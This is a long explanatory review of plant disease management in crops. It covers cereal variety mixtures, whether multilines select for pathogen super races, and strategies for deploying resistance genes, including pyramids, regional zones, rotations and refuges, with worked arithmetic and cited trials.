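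Growers may therefore benefit more from reduced spraying than from higher yields. In 66% of the Danish cases, leaving out one fungicide treatment did not significantly reduce net yield. Replacing fungicide altogether with mixtures is harder, especially against septoria.

Vincent, Hill and Parnell (2025), in *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies*, simulated septoria in a field of winter wheat. They compared four measures other than fungicide: mixing varieties, burying crop residue, sowing later and applying biological controls. Mixing varieties and burying residue gave the lowest yields when used alone. The result for mixtures depends heavily on the assumption that mixing lowers the transmission of the fungus and the susceptibility of the crop by only 1.5%. Used together, the four measures could control the disease about as well as a standard fungicide programme.

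### Wheat blast in Bangladesh

Mixing may also help when farmers cannot get enough seed of a resistant variety. Wheat blast, caused by a form of the rice blast fungus, bleaches the heads and can leave them without grain. Its first outbreak outside South America, in Bangladesh in 2016, affected 15,000 hectares. A resistant variety, BARI Gom 33, was released in 2017, but South Asian farmers depend on government agencies for most new wheat seed, and supplies usually fall short.

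In *Mix and manage*, Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues (2024) tested whether farmers could make the resistant seed go further by mixing in older varieties. Over three seasons from December 2018, they grew BARI Gom 33, the moderately susceptible BARI Gom 30 and the highly susceptible BARI Gom 26 at Jashore, alone and in seven mixtures. Each treatment had five replicates with fungicide and five without. To ensure an epidemic, the researchers sprayed border rows of BARI Gom 26 with spores every week for six weeks and misted the plots.

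The yields below are three-year averages without fungicide. The last column is the weighted average of the same varieties grown alone.

| Seed sown | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Expected from pure stands |
|---|---|---|
| Gom 33 alone | 2.82 | |
| Two thirds Gom 33, one third Gom 30 | 2.63 | 2.60 |
| One third Gom 33, two thirds Gom 30 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Gom 30 alone | 2.16 | |
| One third Gom 33, two thirds Gom 26 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
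| Gom 26 alone | 1.36 | |

Krupnik and colleagues found no significant difference in yield between pure Gom 33 and its two mixtures with Gom 30, and they suggest such mixtures as a stopgap where seed is short. But the mixtures yielded 7% and 12% less than pure Gom 33, about the loss expected from averaging the two varieties' yields, so it would be risky to conclude that mixing caused no loss.

A farmer with only enough Gom 33 seed for a third of the land could sow it unmixed on that third and Gom 30 on the rest, so this is a fairer comparison for the mixture than pure Gom 33. Sowing the two separately would average 2.38 tonnes, while the mixture yielded 2.50 tonnes. Across all seven mixtures, yields were only 2% higher than expected without fungicide and 1% higher with it, so mixing did little harm but also did little to raise the yield from scarce seed.

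Fungicide controlled blast less well than resistance did. Spraying after every inoculation raised yields by 23% on average, but by the last scoring blast had still infected 88% of the heads of sprayed Gom 26, compared with 2% in unsprayed Gom 33.

The effect of mixing on blast itself is harder to judge. In the mixture of two thirds Gom 33 and one third Gom 30, the share of infected heads was 25% below the expected level. A combined disease index fell by 77%, but most of that fall comes from how the index is calculated. It multiplies the share of heads infected by the average share of each head that is diseased, both measured over the whole plot. If a third of the plants are completely diseased and the rest are healthy, each share is 1/3 and the index is 1/9. The weighted average for the pure stands is 1/3, so the index is 67% lower than expected even though no plant is healthier. In the mixture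 of two thirds Gom 33 and one third Gom 26, the index fell by 66%.

Mixing also tended to worsen a second disease, a leaf blight. However, Krupnik and colleagues point out that misting and repeated inoculation spread the spores more evenly than usual, which may have hidden some of the protection a mixture would give on a farm.

### Choosing the components

In the analysis by Borg and colleagues, mixtures of varieties with contrasting resistance also tended to gain more yield, and the advantage was clearer when the disease concerned was severe in the plots. Four varieties reduced septoria more than two in some trials, but the share of resistant plants seems to matter more than the number of varieties.

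Denmark has turned such advice into rules for commercial wheat mixtures. In 2023 a mixture had to meet these conditions:

- It contained three or four registered varieties in equal shares by weight.
- Their heights differed by no more than 20 cm and their ripening dates by no more than five days.
- Each variety had yielded at least 95% as much as a standard mixture over five years of trials, or 97% if it was new.
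- Septoria, stripe rust, leaf rust and powdery mildew each stayed below a limit based on the five most widely grown varieties.

Of the eleven mixtures that companies submitted for 2022/23, four failed at least one test.

The limits on differences in height and ripening may be stricter than necessary. Vidal, Saint-Jean and colleagues (2020), in *Cultivar mixture effects on disease and yield*, found that mixtures could keep their benefits despite differences in both, and suggest combining wheats that differ more than researchers had thought possible. In the Swiss trials, though, the best mixtures generally combined varieties of similar height and development. Similar ripening also makes harvesting easier, so farmers have a reason to prefer it even if it doesn't increase yield.

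Swiss and German researchers seem to disagree about yield as well. The Swiss recommend combining varieties that yield differently when grown alone, whereas Schmidt and colleagues found that large differences made a mixture less likely to outyield its better component. Both could be right, because a mixture of unequal varieties may yield more than their average but less than the best of them. Schmidt and colleagues could predict a mixture's yield fairly well from how its components yielded alone and how each variety tended to perform in mixtures. Differences in other traits had little influence on the gain from mixing.

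If the crop is for milling, the varieties also have to match in grain quality. The Swiss mixtures had less protein than the pure stands but scored higher on the Zeleny test, which indicates baking quality. For the 2023/24 season, Denmark approved its first bread wheat mixture, which combines three varieties already approved for bread.

### How widely farmers grow them

American farmers were sowing wheat mixtures on a large scale by the late 1990s. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, Mundt reports that mixtures made up 12.7% of the soft white winter wheat in Washington State in autumn 1998, or 96,000 hectares, and 10% in Oregon. In Kansas they covered 6.1% of the wheat crop that season, or 227,000 hectares.

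Few places regularly publish the share of wheat grown as variety mixtures, and there is no comparable figure for the United States as a whole. In Kansas, mixtures averaged 11% of the winter wheat area from 2013 to 2022. In France, their share of bread wheat rose from 4.8% in 2017 to 12.2% in 2020. The share rose fastest in Denmark, from 1–2% of winter wheat in 2014–2019 to about 40% in 2023, when the total winter wheat area was just under half a million hectares.

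Danish growers could sell mixtures easily because more than 90% of the country's wheat goes to animal feed, so few of them had to persuade a miller to accept one. Seed companies blended the varieties and sold them ready to sow. Official trial results listed mixtures alongside single varieties, and in 2022/23 three of the ten highest-yielding entries were mixtures. Advisers, breeders, the grain trade and the environment agency promoted mixtures, partly to reduce pesticide use.

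Higher profits also helped. In 105 trials from 2021 and 2022, mixtures yielded an average of 0.14 tonnes per hectare more, and growers gained €40–50 per hectare after paying slightly more for seed. At €200 a tonne, the extra grain would be worth only €28 per hectare, so much of the gain presumably came from using less fungicide.

The Danish rules of 2023 did not require the varieties in a mixture to carry different resistance genes, and companies usually combine wheats from their own range. TystofteFonden (2025), the foundation that runs the official trials, lists a mixture of four varieties as one of its reference standards for winter wheat in 2026. One of the four, Champion, relies on the resistance gene Yr15. Both varieties in the Northumberland blend that Niab pictured with stripe rust in 2025 also relied on this gene.

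## Whether mixtures select for pathogens that attack every component

An old objection to mixing varieties with different resistance genes is that it may favor a super race, a race of the pathogen that overcomes all of those genes. A super race can infect every plant in the field, while a race that overcomes only one of the genes can infect only some of them. If mixing helps a super race to spread, farmers lose the protection of several genes at once, and breeders can no longer rely on those genes in other varieties.

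### The break-even cost of virulence

Suppose a mixture has n varieties in equal shares, each with its own resistance gene, and spores land at random. A simple race, which overcomes one gene, lands on a plant it can infect 1/n of the time. The super race can infect every plant, but on each one it carries n − 1 virulences that it does not need there. If each of these reduces its multiplication by a fraction s per generation, the super race outgrows the simple race when

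n(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ > 1

With three varieties, (1 − s)² has to exceed 1/3, so the break-even cost is about 42%. But this ignores races that overcome two of the three genes, which sometimes do better than either. The table gives each race's multiplication relative to a race that could infect every plant at no cost:

| Cost of each unneeded virulence | Overcomes one gene | Overcomes two | Overcomes all three |
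|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In *Multiline varieties and disease control*, Marshall and Pryor (1978) calculated that in a mixture of n varieties, the super race takes over if s, the fitness penalty for each unnecessary virulence gene, is below 1/n. Simple races prevail if s is above 1/2, and races of intermediate complexity dominate in between. With three varieties, the super race therefore wins if the penalty is below 33%, or below 25% if the penalties add up instead of multiplying. With ten varieties the penalty has to be below 10%, which is an argument for mixtures with many components. Even so, Marshall and Pryor concluded that multilines containing some susceptible plants would give stable control only in rare circumstances.

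### What else helps simple races

Autoinfection favours simple races because a spore that stays on the plant that produced it is always on a plant it can infect. If there are three varieties and half the spores stay on their original plant, a simple race multiplies by 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or 2/3, instead of 1/3. The fitness penalty per extra virulence at which the simple race and the super race multiply equally fast then falls from 42% to 18%.

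Autoinfection also makes mixtures worse at controlling disease. Ostergaard (1983) included it in a model in *Predicting Development of Epidemics on Cultivar Mixtures* and found that simple races did best in the mixtures most like pure stands. She also pointed out that a new crop's first infections come from outside, not from autoinfection, so complex races start each year with an advantage.

Long-lived lesions have a similar effect to autoinfection. Groth (1976), in *Multilines and "Super Races"*, assumed that each generation of lesions dies before the next one sheds spores. Barrett and Wolfe (1978), in *Multilines and Super-Races*, objected that real generations of lesions overlap. An established lesion is already on a suitable plant, so only a simple race's new infections face the 1/n chance of landing on one. In their model of two varieties, with a 25% fitness penalty on the super race,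 the super race outgrows the simple races if disease grows elevenfold per generation, matches them if it doubles and falls behind if it grows by half.

Groth (1978), in *Rebuttal to "Multilines and Super-Races"*, replied that rusts and mildews often spread fast enough for the simpler model to be roughly right. In one example, stem rust increased six- to elevenfold in about a generation. He accepted that slowing an epidemic would weaken selection for complex races, but doubted that multilines could slow one enough by themselves.

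A fungus can also adapt to a variety's genes other than those for major resistance. A race that specialises in one variety may then outperform a super race on that variety, even if virulence doesn't reduce the fungus's fitness. Garrett and Mundt cite an estimate that differences in these other genes account for about a quarter of the effect of mixing on barley mildew. The lines of a multiline differ in little except their resistance genes, so this kind of adaptation should hold back super races better in a variety mixture than in a multiline.

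Lannou and Mundt (1997), in *Evolution of a pathogen population in host mixtures*, simulated successive epidemics on one plot, starting with a very rare race that could attack every component. They used experimental measurements of the fitness penalty of virulence and of adaptation to particular varieties, and each factor greatly slowed that race's rise. The final proportions also depended heavily on where in the plot each race started. The results suggest that a quick takeover is less likely, but they depend on virulence carrying a fitness penalty.

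### Whether virulence has a cost

In Ostergaard's model, the most complex race always wins if virulence is no handicap to the pathogen and the varieties differ only in their major resistance genes. Ostergaard reports that the 1980 theoretical work by Leonard and Czochor assumed unneeded virulence is a handicap. Leonard and Czochor suggested that models might not need a separate term for autoinfection, but Ostergaard found that autoinfection substantially affected disease control. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, Mundt doubts that the handicap is consistently present in agriculture and concludes that neither models nor experiments have settled whether mixtures favour complex races.

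The fitness cost of virulence is hard to measure because two strains that differ in virulence usually differ in other genes too. *Fitness costs associated with unnecessary virulence factors and life history traits* (2010), a study of potato late blight, explains that for many pathogens, researchers cannot make strains that differ in only one avirulence gene. A virulent strain may therefore grow slowly for reasons unrelated to its virulence.

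The evidence from crown rust of oats conflicts. Carson (2009), in *Crown Rust Development and Selection for Virulence in Puccinia coronata*, reports that the average number of resistances overcome by American strains has kept rising, and that many strains carry virulences they do not need, with no obvious handicap. But when Bardin and Leonard grew the rust for ten generations on a fully susceptible oat, some virulences became less common. Carson suggests that other genes in the same strains may have caused this decline. If so, sexual reproduction could separate those genes from the virulences and produce complex races that multiply as fast as simple ones.

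### What happened in oats, barley and wheat

Carson also tested E77, an Iowa oat multiline of ten lines, in St Paul, Minnesota, from 2004 to 2006. E77 had 31–36% less crown rust over the season than the weighted average of its lines grown alone. But the share of rust samples able to attack all ten lines rose during each season, significantly in two of the three, and reached 30% by late 2006. Carson estimated that these races were more abundant on E77 than on its component lines on average, even after allowing for the lower level of disease.

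This was a harsh test because local rust could already attack most of the lines, and the plots lay between hedges of buckthorn. Crown rust reproduces sexually on this shrub, so new combinations of virulence arose every spring. Buckthorn is common near oat fields in the northern United States, though, so some farmers could face similar conditions. Mixing was not the only cause of the rise, because the average number of virulences also increased in nearly all the single-line plots in 2005 and 2006.

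In a more encouraging experiment summarized by Carson, Chin and Wolfe found that complex races made up a growing share of the mildew in a mixture of three barleys. But the mixture had so much less mildew that the total amount of these races was lower than in pure stands. Huang and colleagues later found that complexity rose faster in random barley mixtures than in mixtures sown in rows, as one would expect if autoinfection protects simple races.

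Kolmer grew leaf rust for twelve generations on three wheat multilines, and races that overcame three of the five resistance genes became dominant in all of them. The multilines may not have selected for these races, because the same three virulences also increased on Thatcher, the susceptible parent variety. The strains carrying them may simply have been more vigorous.

In Wolfe's long-term barley trial, mixtures kept their yield advantage as complex races became more common. But these races increased in the mildew arriving from outside the plots, so the trial provides little evidence about whether mixtures produce them. The races also may not have overcome all three varieties in a mixture.

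### Sasanishiki BL

Blast races that could attack several lines of the rice multiline Sasanishiki BL appeared soon after its release. By 1996, the blend's second year, researchers had found a race that could attack all three original lines, according to Koizumi's chapter in the volume edited by Mew and colleagues. Miyagi added a fourth line in 1997. In 1998 a race that could attack the new line appeared in one field, so every line was vulnerable to some local race, although no single race could attack all four.

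Ashizawa, Zenbayashi and Koizumi (2001), in *Pathogenic Races of Pyricularia grisea Isolated from the Rice Multiline, 'Sasanishiki BL'*, describe a milder change. In their samples from 1996 to 2000, only one race could overcome any of the four lines, and it attacked two of them. That race had rarely appeared in Miyagi before the multiline was introduced, and they found no sign that it had come in with certified seed. Koizumi worked on both accounts, so the difference may only reflect which fields the researchers sampled.

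Blast did little damage to Sasanishiki BL in these years. Koizumi attributes this to the rarity of the virulent races, weather that did not favour blast, and the one spray farmers applied to protect the panicles. The multiline therefore explains at most part of the low damage.

Koizumi's plot trials suggest that the number of lines in a blend affects whether races that can attack every line become dominant. In a blend of two lines, races that could attack both were dominant by the second season. In a blend of Sasanishiki and nine other lines, the most common race from 1993 to 1995 could attack only three of the ten, and no race that could attack all ten appeared.

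### How long a complex race stays harmless

A super race can be present for years before it matters, because it usually starts from very few spores. Suppose there is one super-race infection for every million simple ones in a mixture of three varieties. The table shows roughly how many generations pass before the super race is as common as all the simple races together:

| Cost of each unneeded virulence | All spores land at random | Half stay on the same plant |
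|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 34 |
| 10% | 16 | 71 |

At eight generations a season, the time ranges from under two seasons to nearly nine. The time in real fields could fall outside this range, since spores also arrive from elsewhere and a rare race may die out over winter. But the calculation shows why a two- or three-year trial can miss the problem.

If extra virulence slows a pathogen's reproduction, mixing can still control disease after a complex race, one that attacks every variety in the mixture, has taken over. In one of Ostergaard's examples, a complex race in an equal mixture of two varieties multiplied about a fifth more slowly than the specialist race on each. It rose from 17% of infections to 90% in 100 days, but the mixture ended with about four billion infections, compared with 300 trillion in the same varieties grown separately. These totals are unrealistic because the model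 allows unlimited leaf area, but the complex race grew more slowly than the worst race in the pure stands. Ostergaard warns that the number of varieties a race can attack is a poor guide to how well the mixture is working.

If being able to attack every component of a mixture does not reduce a race's fitness, that race spreads through the mixture as fast as an ordinary race spreads through a susceptible variety. Separating plants of the same variety no longer slows it.

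Farmers also have to compare a mixture with using the same genes one after another. If three genes would each last five years alone, using them in sequence would give fifteen years of resistance, so a mixture of all three that lasts ten years is worse. The trials of E77, Sasanishiki BL and Wolfe's barleys did not make this comparison, so they cannot show whether mixing used up resistance faster or more slowly.

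### Changing the blend

Growers can reduce a complex race's advantage by changing the proportions of a mixture. Ishikawa and colleagues report that Miyagi did this in 1997 to stop the race that attacked two of the Sasanishiki lines. The prefecture cut those two lines from 60% of the seed in 1996 to 20%. The race found in 1996 that attacked all three original lines could then infect only 60% of the plants.

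In 2023 Ishikawa and colleagues tested Niigata's scheduled changes of resistant lines by comparing race surveys with the rice planted in areas where virulent races had become common. These races increased when many of the plants were susceptible to them and fell sharply when the share of susceptible plants dropped to 30%. After two or three years at that level, the races no longer appeared in the surveys, even when the share later rose again. This is the best field evidence that planned changes can reduce virulent races.

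Even in Niigata, complex races did better among the deliberately susceptible plants. A race that could attack both susceptible lines became dominant within a few years, while a race that could attack only one faded. The prefecture has kept blast low by limiting how much of the crop the complex race can infect. Its researchers also simulated 15 years of severe epidemics using the changes of line actually made, and no race able to attack the whole multiline emerged.

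This approach needs spare resistance genes, so that the old and new blends do not overlap as East Germany's barley mixtures did. *Host mixtures for plant disease control* describes a newer model in which farmers still needed a fairly large number of resistance genes to keep disease low, even with the added protection of induced resistance. Ishikawa and colleagues doubt that induced resistance helps much in Niigata, because blast is scarce there and several races seldom occur in one place.

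Koizumi and Carson both recommend partial resistance, which would still slow a super race after the major genes had failed. By slowing the whole epidemic, it could also reduce selection for complex races, though perhaps not by much. In Barrett and Wolfe's example, the super race still outcompetes the other races when disease grows sixfold per generation instead of elevenfold.

Japanese breeders have found it hard to combine strong partial resistance to blast with the taste that customers want. Oat breeders have trouble recognising partial resistance to crown rust, because a plant with several major genes can look much like one with partial resistance. Many of the oats that have partial resistance also ripen late or yield poorly.

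## Deploying resistance genes across regions and seasons

Niigata can keep changing its rice multiline because its breeders have spare resistance genes. Breeders of most crops have few genes that still work, so they have to choose carefully where and when to use each one. With two good genes, A and B, they have four basic options.

In a mosaic, some fields carry resistance gene A and others carry gene B. Spores from an A field that land on a B field die unless they can overcome B, so disease spreads more slowly between fields, though not within them. A mixture combines plants carrying A with plants carrying B in the same field, which slows disease within the field too. In a rotation, farmers sow A for a season or more and then switch to B, so a race that has adapted to A loses its host just after harvest has cut its numbers. A pyramid puts both genes into every plant.

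A pathogen race can infect more plants in a mosaic, mixture or rotation as soon as it overcomes one resistance gene, but in a pyramid of two genes it must first overcome both.

### The arithmetic of pyramids

Suppose one spore in a million carries a mutation that overcomes A, and one in a million carries a mutation that overcomes B. If the mutations are independent, the share of spores with both is

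10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. A rust epidemic can produce that many spores. If each of the two million wheat plants on a hectare had 100 lesions, and each lesion shed 3,000 spores, the field would produce 600 billion. Two such hectares would yield about one double mutant, compared with 1.2 million spores able to overcome A. But the double mutant still has to land on a plant with the pyramid, and nearly all spores die before they infect anything.

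Double mutants become much more common if farmers nearby grow varieties with A alone, because a race that overcomes A can multiply there. Once that race makes up 1% of all spores, double mutants occur once in 100 million spores (10⁻² × 10⁻⁶), 10,000 times as often as before, because its spores need only one more mutation.

Sexual reproduction can produce a super race without any new mutation. The blackleg fungus of canola has one copy of each gene. If a race that overcomes resistance gene A mates with one that overcomes resistance gene B, about a quarter of the offspring can overcome both, provided the two fungal genes are inherited independently. Rusts have two copies of each gene and usually need changes in both copies to overcome a resistance gene, so producing a super race tends to take another round of mating.

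Breeders often weaken pyramids by adding a new gene to old ones that the pathogen can already overcome. Park, Boshoff and colleagues describe an Australian example in *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* (2022). Two forage oats released in 1998 probably carried three crown rust genes, Pc38, Pc39 and Pc68, and a race that overcame all three appeared a year later. One of these oats was also sold in Canada as AC Assiniboia. In 1995, about three quarters of the rust samples from the eastern prairies could already overcome Pc38, and a similar share could overcome Pc39, so Pc68 provided most of the resistance. In 2005, crown rust severely damaged Canadian oats carrying these three genes.

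A 2025 test on potatoes found a similar weakness in resistance to a cyst nematode, a tiny worm that attacks the roots. According to *Adaptation of Globodera pallida to Individual Components Compromises the Durability of Pyramided*, growing potatoes with only one of the two resistance components could shorten the useful life of the pyramid, the combination of both. One component gave limited protection alone. The other worked better but seemed unlikely to last if farmers relied on it for long. The paper suggests alternating the pyramid with a different resistance that the adapted nematodes cannot overcome, although only experiments, not field results, support that remedy.

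### Zones for oat genes in North America

Breeders can also use different resistance genes in different regions. Crown rust of oats usually cannot survive the winter north of central Texas, or the hot period between crops in Texas and northern Mexico. Its spores blow north in spring and south in autumn, along a route of about 4,000 kilometres between Mexico and the Canadian prairies.

In 1969 the Iowa plant pathologist J. Artie Browning and colleagues proposed dividing this route into three zones. The southern zone would cover the area where the rust survives the winter, the central zone most of the Mississippi basin, and the northern zone the Canadian prairies and nearby parts of the United States. Breeders would use each crown rust resistance gene in only one zone. Spores that had multiplied on southern oats would then be unable to infect northern oats, and spores returning from the north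 would be unable to infect southern oats.

In theory, two resistance genes would be enough, one for the south and one for the north. Browning and colleagues recommended eight to ten per zone, preferably in multilines, because with fewer genes the fungus might acquire the virulences it needed to attack oats in both zones. They had bred into oat lines about 25 genes, many of which were not yet in any commercial variety, and saw a rare chance to plan the genes' deployment before breeders had used them all.

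Edgar McFadden, who had bred Sr2 into wheat, had already suggested zones for oat stem rust in 1943. His colleagues mostly hoped to combine resistance to every race in one variety, and some thought that spores would blow over a zone.

The best evidence for planting different resistance genes in different zones came from an unplanned change in the 1940s. Many oats in the United States and western Canada shared one gene for stem rust resistance until another disease struck the American varieties. US breeders switched to oats with a different resistance gene, while Canadian farmers kept the old one. A rust race that could attack the new American oats soon became common and blew into Canada, where the old gene stopped it. The races that threatened Canadian oats could not build up on the American crop. This protected Canada but not the United States, because the boundary between the two zones lay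 too far north.

Breeders carried out the 1969 plan only in part. Chong, Leonard and Salmeron (2000), in *A North American System of Nomenclature for Puccinia coronata f. sp. avenae*, wrote that regional deployment was in use. But they also listed Pc38 and Pc39 in oats from both the Canadian prairies and the US Midwest, so breeders were not keeping each gene to one zone. The table gives the share of rust samples that could overcome five genes in 1995:

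| Gene | Where commercial oats carried it | Texas and Oklahoma | Louisiana and Mississippi | Upper Midwest | Eastern Canadian prairies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pc38 | Canada and the Midwest | 27% | 25% | 43% | 74% |
| Pc39 | Canada and the Midwest | 27% | 12% | 31% | 76% |
| Pc58 | Southern US | 12% | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Pc59 | Southern US | 26% | 71% | 30% | 25% |
| Pc40 | None known | 93% | 75% | 78% | 55% |

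For the first four genes, virulence was most common in a region where farmers grew the gene, so the rust population varied by region. This pattern is only limited evidence that growing a gene makes virulence to it more common, because most American samples could overcome Pc40, a gene that no commercial oat was known to carry.

The plan depended on voluntary agreement. A breeder who needed a good gene had little reason to leave it to another zone, and the proposal gave nobody the power to stop breeders from using it. The plan also assumed that clearing buckthorn, the shrub on which crown rust reproduces sexually, had largely eliminated local sources of the disease in Iowa. By 2000 buckthorn was abundant across the Midwest, where new races of the rust could form each spring without any spores from Texas. The 119 samples from the upper Midwest in 1995 contained 92 different combinations of virulence.

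Geography can keep zones apart without an agreement. Park and colleagues report that three oat genes, Pc50, Pc68 and Pc91, were used only in the north of Australia's eastern grain belt. Races that overcame them soon appeared there, but surveys found none in Western Australia. The genes may therefore still be useful in the west, although farmers there have not yet benefited from them.

### Comparing the four options in a model

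In an experiment with nematodes on peppers, pyramids worked best, followed by rotations and then mixtures, but the experiment did not include mosaics. Rimbaud and colleagues used a computer model of cereal rust to compare all four.

The model's landscape was two kilometres square and had about 150 fields. The rust started in fields of a susceptible variety, and the other fields used two resistance genes arranged in one of the four ways. Each gene gave complete immunity until the rust acquired the matching virulence. The researchers varied the share of resistant fields from one sixth to five sixths, how clumped these fields were, the mutation rate and the fitness penalty for virulence. They ran 180,000 simulations of 48 seasons each.

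They counted a gene as lost when a virulent race had established itself on the resistant plants, and measured disease by how much of the crop was diseased over time:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Disease on the susceptible variety while both genes worked | Almost the same for all four |
| Time until the genes failed | Pyramids lasted longest, then mixtures, then mosaics and rotations |
| Disease after both genes had failed | Lowest with rotations |
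| Disease over all 48 seasons | Lowest with pyramids, then rotations, mixtures and mosaics |

The size of the pyramids' advantage depended on the mutation rate. When one spore in ten million acquired virulence against a given resistance gene, no pyramid failed in any run. When one in 10,000 did, almost every mosaic, mixture and rotation lost both genes within the first season, but 30% of pyramids lasted all 48 seasons. At this higher rate, super races, which can overcome both genes, appeared after about half a year on average but took 14 years to infect a resistant plant and 24 to become established. They were slow to spread because they first arose on susceptible plants, where virulence could be a handicap, and because few spores survived each harvest.

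Pyramids did worse at preventing super races when mutations were common and virulence greatly reduced the pathogen's ability to infect susceptible plants. When each virulence cut this infection by 75%, a super race became established in 49% of runs with pyramids and 41% with rotations, but only 11% with mosaics and 9% with mixtures. In a mosaic or mixture, a race that overcomes only one gene can outcompete the super race on plants with that gene. The benefit is limited because both genes have usually been overcome by then, each by a different race.

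The model assumed that no virulent race existed at the start and that the rust never reproduced sexually, and both assumptions favour pyramids. It probably also overstated the value of rotations, because all the resistant fields switched genes at the same time. An adapted race therefore lost the variety it could infect everywhere at once, whereas on real farms some neighbour usually still grows it. Rimbaud and colleagues suggest combining the two best options by rotating different pyramids, as long as no pathogen has already overcome their genes.

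A 2025 model of parasitic lice on farmed salmon shows how sexual reproduction can change which deployment strategy best slows adaptation. In *Modelling the Effectiveness of Gene‐Edited Salmon at Sea Lice Control*, a few lice carried from the start gene variants that helped them survive on edited fish, and mating brought these variants together. Lice adapted faster when every edited salmon had all the edits than when different farms used different ones, but combining the edits still gave the best control of lice overall. Each edit killed only a modest share of lice, so the result may not apply to genes that give near-immunity.

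### How much land, and which fields

Breeders and farmers also have to decide how much land to plant with a resistant variety and whether to group the fields. Papaïx, Rimbaud and colleagues (2017), in *Differential impact of landscape‐scale strategies for crop cultivar deployment on disease dynamics*, simulated one susceptible variety and one resistant variety over 50 years. The resistant variety combined a major gene with partial resistance. The best layout depended on the aim:

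- For the least disease while the major gene works, plant most fields with the resistant variety and scatter them.
- To make the major gene last, plant few fields with it and group them together.
- For the least disease after the fungus has adapted, plant about half the land with each variety and scatter the fields.

Scattered resistant fields intercept spores travelling between susceptible fields, but they also have more neighbours from which a virulent mutant can arrive. Grouping the resistant fields reduces this contact but lets disease spread more easily among the susceptible ones. The major gene usually did not last long in these simulations, and in almost 40% of runs it failed within two years.

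In the model of Rimbaud and colleagues, genes also lasted longer when nearly all the land grew resistant crops, since the rust then had few places to live and mutate. Papaïx and colleagues always found that genes lasted longer when resistant crops covered a low share of the land. A very high share is risky in any case, because one virulent race can then attack most of the crop, as happened with Yr15.

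The best share of the resistant variety also depends on where infections come from. *Epidemiological and evolutionary management of plant resistance* (Fabre, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) modelled a pathogen such as a virus in 400 fields, with wild plants that harboured it between crops. When most infections spread from field to field, it was best to sow close to half the fields with the resistant variety and the rest with a susceptible one. When most came from wild plants and the pathogen needed two mutations to overcome the gene, it was usually best to sow only the resistant variety, which cut damage by more than 99% in most cases. When most infections stayed within a field, even the best share cut damage by more than 90% only if epidemics had been fairly mild before the resistant variety was introduced.

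Fabre and colleagues also tried changing the share of the resistant variety every three years. The best plans often switched from nearly all resistant to nearly all susceptible. Where a constant share had left substantial damage, changing it reduced damage by a further 8 percentage points on average if infections stayed within fields, and by 11 points if they came from wild plants and one mutation could overcome the gene. It made almost no difference when infections spread mainly between fields. These gains depend on the virulent strain becoming rare again once farmers withdraw the gene, which happens with some viruses but not with all pathogens.

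### Diversification tables in Britain

From the mid-1970s, British advisers published variety diversification tables for stripe rust of wheat and powdery mildew of barley to help individual farms diversify their crops' resistance. The tables grouped varieties by which pathogen races could attack them, using results from the national survey. A farmer could look up two groups, see whether disease was likely to spread between them, and choose varieties from different groups for neighbouring fields or for a mixture.

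Farmers could use the tables without any agreement with their neighbours, but the tables did not limit how much of the country relied on one gene, and Yr17 still became widespread in the 1990s. The tables also work less well against complex races, such as the one that overcame Yr17. It is hard to tell how much disease the tables prevented, because the farmers who followed them were scattered among those who did not.

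### Rotating canola resistance in Australia

Australian canola growers have a stronger reason to follow this kind of advice. Blackleg, a fungal disease that rots the base of the stem, survives on the stubble of old crops. Most of the spores that infect a new crop come from stubble within a few hundred metres, so growers who change resistance genes get much of the benefit themselves.

Australia's canola industry learned the risk of relying on one gene in 2003, when blackleg resistance from a wild relative of canola failed on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula about three years after its release. Some growers lost most of their crop. Since the early 2010s, the industry has labelled varieties with letters for their resistance groups, which show the major genes they carry. Advisers tell growers to change groups if they have used the same one for several years and blackleg is getting worse. Most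 spores from the old stubble then land on plants they cannot infect. In Australian field experiments, canola had less blackleg when it followed a crop with different resistance genes.

Researchers also grow varieties from each group in monitoring plots around the country. In 2011 these plots showed that the resistance of group D was failing on the Eyre Peninsula. Growers received a warning before sowing in 2012. It came too late to save the resistance in that district, but researchers estimated that switching varieties saved about A$13 million.

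### A refuge for wheat midge in Canada

The orange wheat blossom midge is a small fly whose larvae feed on developing grain. The wheat gene Sm1 makes the grain react so that the larvae stop feeding and die. Breeders had no other well-tested major gene against the midge, so since 2010 seed companies have protected Sm1 by selling Canadian wheat that carries it as a blend containing about 10% of a susceptible variety.

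The susceptible plants provide a refuge where ordinary midges survive. Suppose a midge needs two copies of a virulence gene to survive on Sm1 wheat, and one in a million has them. If every plant carried Sm1, only these midges would survive, and they would mate with one another. With a 10% refuge, ordinary survivors outnumber them by about 100,000 to one. A virulent midge will almost certainly mate with an ordinary one, and most of their offspring will have only one copy and die on Sm1 plants. A refuge would not work against a rust that reproduces by cloning.

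Growers sign a stewardship agreement that lets them save seed for only one generation after buying certified seed, because the share of susceptible plants can drift. The scheme's promoters estimated from models that Sm1 might last about ten years without a refuge and 90 or more with one. The gene was still controlling midge across the prairies in the early 2020s. But it was also still working in Britain, where farmers had grown Sm1 wheat for well over a decade without a planned refuge. Britain's fields of susceptible wheat may have acted as a refuge, so Canada's record is encouraging but does not show that the blend was necessary.

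### A gene as a shared resource

A resistance gene is a shared resource that farmers can use up. Each grower gains by planting the best gene now, but all of them lose when it fails. Suppose 1,000 farms each grow a hectare of wheat, and a new gene is worth €50 per hectare a year. If the gene lasts 12 years when half the farms use it but only four when all of them do, planting it on every farm reduces its total value from €300,000 to €200,000.

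Now suppose all the farms are using the gene and one farmer stops. If each farm that stops extends the gene's useful life by the same amount, one farm adds eight years divided by 500, or about six days. The farmer loses €200 over the four years, while the other 999 gain 80 cents each, or about €800 together. The farmers gain as a group, but none has a reason to stop first. Breeders are in a similar position, since a company that holds back a good gene may lose sales to one that uses it.

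Advice is the cheapest way to coordinate the use of resistance genes, and it works best when the person who follows it gets the benefit. Growers who follow advice on blackleg largely do, but this is much less true of rusts, because their spores can travel hundreds of kilometres. Advice can also work when only a few people have to agree. For example, California's wheat breeders followed the advice to pair Yr15 with Yr5.

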